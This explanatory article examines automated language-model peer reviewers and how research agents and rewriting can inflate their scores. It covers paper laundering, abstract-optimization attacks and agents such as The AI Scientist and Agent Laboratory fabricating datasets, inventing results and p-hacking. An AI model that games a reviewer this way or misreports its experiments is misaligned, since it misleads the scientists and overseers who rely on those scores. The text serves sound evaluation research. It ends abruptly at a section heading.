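# Automated language-model peer reviewers as a target that AI research agents can game

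## How AI research systems come to be scored by AI reviewers

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a group of them, that reads a research paper and returns a written review, numerical scores and often a recommendation to accept or reject. Research agents are language-model systems that do research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers, with little human help. Since 2024, developers have used automated reviewers to score papers written by research agents, and they either report the score or feed it back into the agent's work. This process imitates peer review among machine-learning researchers, so what the score means depends on how that peer review works.

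### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences. The organizers send each submitted paper to several reviewers, most of them researchers in the same field. A reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks questions and gives numerical ratings. These usually cover soundness, presentation and contribution, along with an overall rating, often from 1 to 10, called the review score. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then reads the reviews and the discussion and recommends whether to accept the paper.

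The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions in its latest round, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper and four per reviewer. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the conference accepted 5,355, which was 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those that stayed until a decision. The conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026) gives the previous year's acceptance rate as 32% of 11,603 submissions. It also lists 1,634 area chairs for the 2026 round, about one for every twelve papers. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, accept a much larger share of submissions.

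The scores inform the area chair's decision but don't determine it, and they were under pressure before review was automated. During ICLR's 2026 round, a malicious user released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and ICLR began to receive reports of collusion attempts and threats that made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. The organizers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal and asked newly assigned area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended.

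Human scores are also noisy. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has run experiments in which two separate committees judged the same papers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), these experiments show that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Developers still use human scores and decisions as the standard for automated reviewers because no better record of paper quality exists at that scale.

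### The AI Scientist, from idea to paper

The best-known research agent with a built-in reviewer is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academic partners in Britain and Canada. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes an extended one. The system does machine learning research, where experiments can run entirely on a computer.

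The system first proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature and discards ideas too close to existing work. In the first version, a coding assistant edits a small working program supplied by a person, runs up to five experiments in sequence, and tries up to four times to fix code that crashes. The later version can write the starting program itself, and it explores a tree of experiments, carrying the most promising branch forward from stage to stage. Both versions keep notes on the results, which the system uses to fill in a blank conference template section by section, with up to 20 rounds of literature search to find citations. Finally, an automated reviewer prompted with the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines scores the paper.

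One of the 2024 papers, on a method for generating data points in two dimensions, reported a "3.3% improvement" on a dataset where the error had grown from 0.090 to 0.093. Lu and colleagues caught the mistake when they read the paper themselves. The automated review missed it, though the weaknesses it listed included thin theory, heavy computing requirements and simple datasets. It recommended rejection and gave the paper an overall score of 5, compared with an average of around 6 for accepted NeurIPS papers.

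Reading papers this closely takes time, and the system produces them quickly. The 2024 version could write hundreds of papers a week at less than $15 each. An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), produced seven manuscripts for $42, or $6 each, plus about three and a half hours of human work per manuscript. Other systems have since worked at a similar pace. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At ICLR's usual four reviews per paper, that run would need about 400 reviews, a full season's work for more than 90 reviewers.

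Human review is slow as well as scarce. A conference takes months to reach its decisions, whereas *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the *Nature* article, reports that its system writes a paper in between several hours and somewhat more than 15. Conference review is therefore too slow for a developer who wants to compare ten versions of an agent. Sakana AI says it built its Automated Reviewer to evaluate AI-generated science at scale "without exhausting human reviewers". In the 2024 system, a review cost between $0.25 and $0.50.

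### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A review score is a proxy for the quality of research, which cannot be measured directly. A proxy may work well enough as long as nobody acts on it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing on the auditing of British universities, put the idea in the words now generally known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Review Arcade* (2026), a study of AI reviews of papers on language processing, applies the law to this setting. Once authors optimize papers for AI reviews, the reviews may no longer reflect quality reliably, even if they did at first. Strathern's wording is rather absolute. A score that authors optimize for may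 well lose only part of its value, and how much it loses has to be measured.

Reward hacking, a related term in machine learning, means raising a system's reward or score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term does not imply intent to deceive, because a system that tries many variations and keeps those that score well can arrive at a hack without internally representing it as one.

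Baumann and colleagues took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, gave a language model the source file of each together with an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. The model ran no new experiments, and no person supervised the result. They call this procedure paper laundering. The AI review score rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, at a cost of about $0.25 a paper. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Changes that went beyond style mostly added interpretations that the experimental findings did not support.

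A clearer paper arguably deserves a slightly higher score, since reviewers also rate presentation, and Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a manuscript more readable. But the rise cannot reflect a better experiment, because no experiment was improved. Rewriting can also lower scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the rhetoric of 120 ICLR submissions while preserving the reported content. Low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall.

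### Four uses of the score

How far a review score becomes a target depends on how people use it. They may report it, select papers by it, revise papers to raise it, or train the writing model on it. The pressure to optimize the score grows in that order, because each use creates more opportunity to find whatever the reviewer rewards, whether or not it deserves the reward.

The mildest use of an AI reviewer's scores is to report them. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models and plotted the review scores of the resulting papers against each model's release date. Scores rose with newer models, and also with the number of experiments the system could try. Sakana AI describes the first trend as a scaling law and expects future versions to be substantially more capable. The agent never receives these scores, so it cannot adapt to them, which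 makes the trend more credible than if the agent had been optimized for high scores. However, newer models probably write better prose as well as run better experiments, and a reviewer that responds to prose would also give them higher scores.

Lu and colleagues designed the 2024 system to use review scores to select the best papers for a growing archive, which the agent would draw on for its next ideas. In the published runs, they skipped this step and generated all the ideas in advance to save time, and saw no fall in the average review score. Selection could still raise the score a laboratory reports. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the writer, 38 finished papers on diffusion models (a technique for generating images and other data) averaged 3.82, and the best scored 6.0. A laboratory that kept only the best paper could show a score more than two points higher without changing a word. Part of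 that difference may reflect the paper's quality, and part may be chance variation in the reviewer's scores.

Some systems go further and revise a paper in response to AI reviews. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that takes an existing paper through five rounds of AI feedback, which takes about nine hours on one graphics processor and costs $65. Between rounds the system can search the literature and run new experiments, so a higher score may reflect better research. Scores do not always rise from round to round. One computer-vision paper started at 5 and then received 4, 3, 6, 7 and 6. The results use the highest score, 7, so this process also involves selection. A separate AI reviewer's score for the same paper rose less, from 5.6 to 6.1, but for another paper the separate reviewer's score rose more than the original reviewer's. Kong and colleagues mention a comparable system,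 ARIS, which raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight while running more than 20 experiments and removing unsupported claims. An outside observer cannot tell from such a rise alone whether it came from the experiments or the wording.

Training puts the most pressure on the score because it changes the writer model, not just one paper. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) gives CycleResearcher as its main example of a system that uses generated reviews to reward the writer model. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled three drafts at a time, scored them with a reviewer model, and trained the writer to favour the highest-scoring draft over the lowest. Any habit that raises the reviewer's score can carry over into every later paper. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had the writer make up its experimental results to speed up training. A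 paper's score could therefore rise without any experiment being run.

Pressure on the score can also build up across a research community without anyone designing a loop. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. A share *x* of authors write mainly to get papers accepted, while the rest do exploratory work. A share *y* of reviews rely on superficial signs of merit, while the rest involve careful checking. An author gains α + β*y* from writing for acceptance, and a reviewer gains γ + κ*x* from superficial assessment. If β and κ are positive, each habit encourages the other, because superficial reviewing rewards authors who write for it and the resulting load of papers makes careful reviewing less attractive. If each habit also brings a loss when the other is absent (α and γ are negative) and a gain when the other is universal (α + β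 and γ + κ are positive), the community has two stable states, one of exploration with careful review and one of acceptance-seeking with superficial review. Which state it reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each side adapts. The paper describes a mechanism and does not forecast the fate of any conference, and the numbers in its simulations are illustrative. The model explains how a review system could keep issuing decisions and rewarding participants while its scores become less informative about the science.

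When a research agent's score rises after a change of model, a round of selection, a revision or training, the people who run or audit the agent need to know what evidence would show that the research improved too.

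## Building an automated reviewer and checking it against human decisions

Before asking what raises a review score, an operator needs to know how well the reviewer judges papers that nobody has optimized for it. The usual test compares the reviewer's verdicts with past conference decisions. Lu and colleagues describe how they built and tested The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, which makes it a good example to work through.

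### How the Automated Reviewer works

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a relatively cheap reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt contains the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and tells the model to act as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine learning venue. The model receives the manuscript as a PDF and fills in the usual conference review form, with an overall score from 1 to 10. It also lists limitations and ethical concerns, rates its own confidence and gives a preliminary accept or reject decision. The system generates five independent reviews of each paper this way. The model then acts as an area chair, looks for consensus among the reviews and makes the final decision.

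Pooling five reviews reduces random variation between runs. It does much less to correct errors that the model makes every time, since all five reviews come from the same model with the same instructions. The reviewer also receives only the manuscript, so it cannot compare the reported results with the code or logs behind them.

Other developers train a model on past reviews instead of relying on a prompt. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* lists OpenReviewer, a small model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, as well as systems that divide the work among several agents. It names overly positive and generic feedback as a known weakness of prompting alone. Leniency is also the Automated Reviewer's main weakness.

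### Agreement with ICLR decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on ICLR papers because, they write, no other main machine learning conference releases all its accept and reject decisions. One test set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The model's training data may have included those papers and their outcomes, so its results could partly reflect memorization. The second set contained papers from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

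The false positive rate is the share of papers the conference rejected that the automated reviewer accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of papers the conference accepted that the reviewer rejects. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two rates. A reviewer that flips a coin or gives every paper the same verdict scores 0.5.

| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score |
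|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The fall from 0.69 to 0.66 is no larger than either reported margin (0.04 and 0.03), so memorized decisions probably explain little of the result. The reviewer also matches the human committees on balanced accuracy, but it errs mainly by accepting papers, while they err mainly by rejecting them. In 2025 it accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. The human committees accepted 17% of the papers that their counterparts rejected, and rejected 52% of those that their counterparts accepted.

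The reviewer looks less impressive on plain accuracy, the share of all decisions it matches. On the 2017–2024 papers, it matched 65% of the decisions, the same share that rejecting every paper would have matched. On the 2025 papers, it matched 63%, compared with 56% for rejecting every paper.

Lu and colleagues also report that the reviewer outperforms people on the F1 score, which combines the share of acceptable papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. However, F1 tends to rise with the proportion of acceptable papers in the test set. ICLR accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, whereas the NeurIPS committees accepted little more than a quarter of theirs. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would have an F1 score of 0.61, above the human figure of 0.49. The F1 comparison is therefore a poor reason to rank the Automated Reviewer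 above a human committee.

### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

The human figures come from the 2021 run of the NeurIPS two-committee experiment, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The organizers sent about 10% of submissions, 882 papers, to both committees, which made different recommendations on 23% of them. This rate is low only because each committee rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If the committees had chosen at random, the figure would have been about three quarters, so their decisions contain some information about the papers, but not much.

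The human row in the table matches what the experiment's counts give if one committee's decisions are treated as the truth and the other's as predictions. It therefore describes a whole committee, with several reviewers and an area chair. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because ICLR and NeurIPS received different papers, but argue that no other modern experiment allows a better one.

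Noise in human decisions limits this kind of validation. When a committee rejects a sound paper through bad luck, a reviewer that accepts it is marked wrong, so even a perfect judge of quality would lose points, by an unknown amount. Noise probably does not explain most of the Automated Reviewer's false positives, though, because a second human committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected.

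A larger test set would also not show whether a reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66 by tracking the soundness of the research or by tracking other things that sway committees. In the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), the organizers listed decorative mathematics, positive results and citations among the known sources of bias in human reviewing. A model that has learned these biases will agree with past decisions more often, and an agent could exploit every one of them.

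*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, examined an earlier run of the experiment, from 2014. They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective differences. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between the scores and later citations. They also traced rejected papers to where they were eventually published, and found that those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that human scores identify weak papers better than they rank good ones.

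### How often an acceptance is correct

The false positive rate matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 papers, that 50 of them (5%) deserve acceptance, and that the reviewer has its 2025 error rates. It accepts 83% of the 50 good papers, or about 42, and 52% of the other 950, or 494. Only about 8% of the papers it accepts deserve it. In general, if a share *b* of the papers deserve acceptance, the share of acceptances that are correct is

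*b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. With *b* at 0.44, as in the 2025 test set, the formula gives about 56%. "Deserve" here means only that a human committee accepted the paper, or would have, so the noise in human decisions affects these figures as well.

The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent. The reviewer's false positive rate has a margin of error of ±0.10, which puts the 8% between about 7% and 9%. On the same batch, a human committee with the NeurIPS error rates would miss more than half of the good papers, and only about 13% of its acceptances would be correct.

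Rejections are more reliable, partly because so few papers in the batch deserve acceptance. The reviewer rejects about 464 of the 1,000 papers, and only eight or nine of these are good. An operator could reasonably use it to thin out a large batch before people read the rest. But if an agent seldom writes good papers, an acceptance from this reviewer is weak evidence that a given paper is good.

### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

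In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng describe another design, generally known as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. They offer it free to authors who want quick feedback. The system converts a paper to text and writes search queries about the paper's benchmarks, its problem and related techniques. It then searches the preprint server arXiv for recent work, selects the most relevant papers from their titles and abstracts, and summarizes them, reading some in full. The model uses these summaries when writing its review, which should help it judge novelty.

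In the version that gives a score, Jiang and Ng ask the model to rate seven qualities of a paper rather than the paper as a whole: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the community, and treatment of prior work. They then combine the seven ratings into a score from 1 to 10, using a linear regression fitted to 150 submissions to ICLR 2025.

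Jiang and Ng tested the score on 147 other submissions from the same year. Its Spearman correlation with one human reviewer's score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. (Spearman correlation compares rankings; 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) They take this as a sign that the system is approaching human-level performance.

The result puts the system level with one human reviewer, but conferences rely on several. A standard calculation from measurement theory gives a rough estimate of the difference. If reviewers' errors are independent and two reviewers correlate at 0.41, a single reviewer should correlate at about √0.41, or 0.64, with the consensus of a very large panel. The AI score would correlate with that consensus at about 0.42/0.64, or 0.66, and the average of four reviewers, the usual number at ICLR, at about 0.86. Reviewers' errors are not fully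 independent, so these numbers are approximate, but the system is not yet a substitute for a panel.

Jiang and Ng also report how well the score predicts acceptance, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AI score reached 0.75 and a single human score reached 0.84. They point out that the human score has an advantage because it contributed to the decision. Lu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.65 for their own reviewer on ICLR 2025 papers, with a margin of 0.10. The two AI figures come from different samples, and only Jiang and Ng fitted their system to that year's scores. Jiang and Ng also do not name the underlying language model, so an outsider cannot check whether its training data included the 2025 reviews.

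### Judging the criticisms themselves

Two reviewers can recommend rejecting a paper for different reasons, and one of those reasons may be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore examined individual criticisms instead of verdicts. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct criticism was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

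The best human reviewer of each paper was correct more often (92.3%) than GPT-5.2 (86.2%), Claude (83.7%) or Gemini (81.9%). But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to matter more. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer and 36.2% for the worst. The rates for Claude and Gemini were not significantly different from the best human reviewer's.

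These strong results make it hard to dismiss AI reviews as empty prose, but some features of the study may have favoured the AI reviewers. Each could make at most five points, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter bar for the AI, but a reviewer limited to five points can also leave out its weakest ones. The AI reviewers backed each point with quotations and comments, and people may mistake length for quality. At the NeurIPS session, the computer scientist Nihar Shah described a randomized trial in which his team padded reviews with useless text and average ratings rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

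The scientists' comments reveal 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, faulted a particle physics paper for not releasing material that physicists at CERN customarily keep within their collaboration. The AI reviewers also made excessive demands and overlooked things that were in the paper. One complained that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript set out the correction with an equation. But the AI reviewers also checked statistics and read submitted code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. The Automated Reviewer receives only a PDF, so it cannot read submitted code.

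The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. When two criticisms came from different AI reviewers, they made the same point about the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Combining several models therefore adds less independent judgment than combining several people, and combining five runs of one model probably adds even less.

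Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 78 papers from their material and used it to test the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, with an AI judge in place of the scientists. The judge rated 59.8% of the Stanford reviewer's criticisms correct, significant and well supported. The Stanford reviewer raised 45.4% of the points that human reviewers had made and that the scientists had rated highly on all three counts. Kim and colleagues' own reviewing tool, in its best configuration, scored 95.5% and 42.3% on the same two measures. They have an interest in their own tool doing well, and the papers came from the natural and health sciences, where Jiang and Ng expect the Stanford system to be less accurate because it searches only arXiv. The benchmark tests comments, not the score from 1 to 10, so it does not independently check the 0.42 correlation.

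A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer finds it. Shah's team wrote three variants of a paper, each with one major error in a key contribution. GPT-4 consistently found one of the errors, found another only sometimes and with steering, and missed the third. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but the method doesn't depend on past human scores. Shah and colleagues have since assembled 713 pairs of full papers and errors for such tests.

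### Papers written by research agents

All these tests used papers written by people, or at least treated them as ordinary human submissions. The error rates apply to agents' papers only if the same signs distinguish good work from bad in both, which is doubtful. When human authors present a full table of results, they have usually run the experiments. Presumably few ICLR submissions contain wholly invented results, so testing the reviewer on them shows almost nothing about how it treats such results.

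Agents invent results much more often. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks, found that fabricated experimental results and hallucinated methods were widespread in agents' work. At the NeurIPS session, Shah reported that Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist both made up datasets when tested and presented the results as if they came from the original ones. Both also p-hacked, trying several analyses and reporting the favourable ones. Even a careful reader with a good record on human papers may be unable to detect this from the manuscript. Shah recommends that agents' developers submit the code and logs of the entire workflow along with the paper.

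The validation papers, whose authors had never seen the Automated Reviewer's scores, are even less representative of papers that an agent has optimized for those scores. Selecting or revising papers by score can raise the false positive rate well above 0.52 without any change to the reviewer, because the rate also depends on the papers being reviewed.

### The case for comparing systems

Sakana AI concludes from the ICLR results that the Automated Reviewer is probably as reliable as human reviewers at scoring "newly written AI papers". The phrase seems to mean new papers about AI, which the ICLR test covered, rather than papers written by AI. Still, the company and its academic partners mainly use the reviewer to compare versions of their agent, which requires less reliability than judging a single paper.

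Suppose that a paper's score has the form

score = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × polish + noise,

where *a* is the reviewer's general leniency, and polish stands for everything in the presentation that moves the score without improving the research. When an operator subtracts one system's average score from another's, *a* cancels out. The leniency that ruined the acceptances in the example above does no harm here. Noise shrinks as the number of papers grows. Lu and colleagues averaged 30 papers at each setting when they varied the number of experiments, which reduces the random error to less than a fifth of its size for a single paper. When they compared writer models, each average covered only three or six papers, although the trend across all the models was statistically clear.

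The remaining difference in score is *b* times the difference in quality plus *c* times the difference in polish. The comparison is therefore sound if the reviewer responds to quality at all and either the two systems write equally polished papers or polish has little effect on the score. Varying the number of experiments with the same writer model comes closer to equal polish than comparing an old model with a new one. Testing whether polish has little effect requires keeping the research fixed and changing only the text.

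## Testing whether rewriting alone raises the score

The most direct way to test how an AI reviewer responds to wording is to have it score a set of papers, have a language model rewrite each paper without running any new experiments, and have the same reviewer score the rewrites. The tester then subtracts each paper's first score from its second and averages the differences. Because the test compares each paper with itself, differences in quality between papers cancel out. In the simple score model above, what remains is *c* times the change in polish, plus noise.

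An AI reviewer may give the same file a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. With that much noise, many papers will seem to improve even if nobody has touched them, so the tester needs many papers or several reviews of each version. Picking papers because one AI review scored them low also creates a false gain, since some of those scores were low by chance and a second review will tend to be higher even if the text hasn't changed. A rewriter may also change more than the wording, so someone has to check the edits.

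### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues tested this on their 60 ICLR papers with two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and four rewriting prompts. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across the 24 conditions. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition, and gains outnumbered losses for every reviewer. The rewriter was told to keep every figure and table and to stay within 5% of the original length, so added length probably explains little of the rise. Only one of the four prompts asked the rewriter to bias an AI reviewer through its phrasing, so the effect does not depend on that request. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 throughout, and the GPT reviewers tended to give larger gains than Claude, which may reflect a preference for text from a related model.

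All four prompts told the rewriter to fix the weaknesses listed in the AI review. Research agents revise drafts in much the same way, but this instruction makes the experiment an imprecise test of wording. A rewriter can add an explanation the authors had left out, which is a real improvement, or it can make up the missing evidence. Baumann and colleagues read five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but some papers now contained results that nobody had obtained. Five papers are too few to estimate how much of the 0.45 comes from clearer explanation, style or made-up evidence.

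The word counts cover all 60 papers. On average, the rewriter added 52.4 hedging words to a paper and removed 29.4, a net gain of 23. It added 33.5 emphatic words and removed 23.0, a net gain of about 10. (Baumann and colleagues report these changes as +78% and +45%, but the percentages compare additions with removals. They do not mean that a rewritten paper contained 78% more hedging.)

These counts don't fit the idea that AI reviewers reward confidence. One possible explanation is that the reviewer was instructed to reward authors for being open about limitations. Nearly 12% of GPT-5.1's reviews praised an "honest discussion of limitations", so a few well-placed qualifications might raise a score. But Baumann and colleagues did not vary hedging separately, so the extra hedges may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

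### Rewriting only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues at Oxford (2026) changed much less of each paper. They rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main sample was 80 rejected papers. People had written 40 of them for ICLR 2025, and AI systems had written the other 40 for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that accepted AI authors and used AI reviewers.

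They tried three strategies: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contributions. For each strategy, a program generated candidate abstracts, usually four per round for five rounds. It averaged the scores from six AI reviews of each candidate and kept the best one if it beat the current abstract. This process searches for a high score, whereas Baumann and colleagues rewrote each paper once. The search still took only about five minutes and cost about $1 for a typical conference paper.

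To check the winning abstract, Li and colleagues sampled eight reviews of the paper with its original abstract and eight with the new one. They counted a success only if the average score rose and the rise was statistically significant (one-sided test, p < 0.05). When they took the best result from the three strategies, about 38% of papers met this standard. Writing a new abstract from a summary was the most effective strategy.

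Taking the best of three strategies makes a chance pass more likely, but not by enough to explain the result. If rewriting had no effect, each strategy would pass the test for about 5% of papers, and at least one of the three would pass for no more than about 15%. The study also found that more than 60% of papers had a higher average score after at least one kind of rewriting. This figure is much less informative, because scoring an unchanged paper again would give a higher average nearly half the time, and the best of three attempts would do so more often.

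Li and colleagues report average rises of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, but these averages include only the successful papers. If the other papers gained nothing, the averages over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3. Those are close to the 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found, so the larger numbers are not evidence that rewriting an abstract works better than rewriting a whole paper.

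Papers with low scores were easier to improve. Where the original AI reviews averaged below 4, a clear rejection, more than 50% of papers passed the test, and the successful ones gained at least 1.25 points. For borderline papers, the success rate was below 30% and the gain was about 0.75 points. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues grouped the papers by the same reviews they used as the baseline, although averaging eight reviews limits this effect. Low scores also have further to rise. Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied rhetoric. For a batch of stronger papers, the success rate would probably be lower than 38%.

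The evidence for journal papers is thin. Li and colleagues also tested 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, using the most effective strategy and a stricter reviewing form. Four passed with Gemini 3 Flash, and the average gain was 0.66 points. Only one passed with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is what chance would produce. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up only 1.5% of the text.

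Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead editors and area chairs to accept papers they would otherwise reject. That is plausible, but they ran no experiment with editors or area chairs. They also did not measure how people judge the rewritten abstracts. Their mathematical description of the attack defines an admissible rewrite *x*′ of a paper *x* as one for which

|*V*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*)| ≤ ε,

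where *V* is the score that careful human experts would give and ε allows for noise in human review. The claim that people would rate both versions equally is therefore an assumption of the study. For the strategy that preserves meaning, a language model checked that the two abstracts were equivalent, which makes the assumption more reasonable but does not test it.

### Why one rewrite works on several reviewers

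Changing the reviewer does not solve the problem, because an author can influence an AI reviewer without knowing which model it runs on. Li and colleagues optimized abstracts against one model, then had other models score them, including larger models from the same company and models from a different one. They also changed the reviewing instructions. The success rate generally fell, but the successful rewrites gained about as much as before. In the other study, papers rewritten by GPT models also scored higher when Claude reviewed them.

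Part of the reason AI reviewers respond similarly is that they judge papers by similar standards. Baumann and colleagues compared scores from two AI reviewers with the scores that ICLR's human reviewers gave before the rebuttal.

| Scores compared | Pearson correlation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 | 112,180 |
| Two human reviewers, 60-paper sample | 0.14 | 359 |
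| GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer | 0.26 | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human reviewer | 0.12 | 238 |
| Either AI reviewer and a human reviewer | 0.15 | 476 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 60 |

AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15, but human reviewers agreed with one another about as weakly. By the calculation used earlier for the Stanford reviewer, even a perfect judge of the human consensus would correlate at only √0.18, or about 0.42, with a single human score. Jiang and Ng found a much higher correlation between human reviewers, 0.41. Discussion may explain part of the difference, since reviewers' scores often converge after the rebuttal, but Jiang and Ng also used papers from a different year and a different type of correlation.

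The 0.49 between the two AI reviewers is the more unusual number in the table. It comes from only 60 papers, with a margin of error from about 0.27 to 0.66, but even the lower end is above the human figures. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores: GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people.

Baumann and colleagues then analyzed reviews that ICLR had received. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated review and one other, the average score from the AI-generated reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.822 for the average score from the other reviews, which Baumann and colleagues call human.

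This comparison favours people, because the human average usually rests on more reviews and is less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, human scores kept a modest advantage, 0.798 against 0.751 for AI scores, which is less than half the original gap. The area chairs who made the decisions could also see both kinds of review. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, the AI scores would predict decisions less well even if they were as accurate as the human scores.

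The text of AI reviews is also more uniform than that of human reviews. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. For reviews of different papers, it was 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1.

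Much of this uniformity came from the experimental setup, in which every AI review followed one prompt and one template. At ICLR, where reviewers presumably used their own prompts, reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486 if they were AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. Claude's most common stock phrase appeared in 21.7% of its experimental reviews, while the most common phrase in ICLR's AI-generated reviews appeared in 0.8% of them. However, someone who runs an automated reviewer normally uses one prompt and one template too, so the larger differences found in the experiment are the relevant ones for a research agent's developer.

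*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compares reviews claim by claim, to avoid mistaking a shared style for shared criticisms. Pairs of ICLR reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written overlapped more than other pairs, by 3.0 points in one comparison and 4.5 in another. To find out how much of this difference AI editing could explain, the study had a language model edit two reviews of each paper. Polishing the language raised their overlap by only 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline of it raised the overlap by 0.9. The flagged reviews therefore seem to share criticisms as well as phrasing, which agrees with the overlap that Kim and colleagues found among AI reviewers. This also suggests why rewrites transfer, since a revision that answers one AI reviewer's complaints will often answer another's.

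### Confident wording on its own

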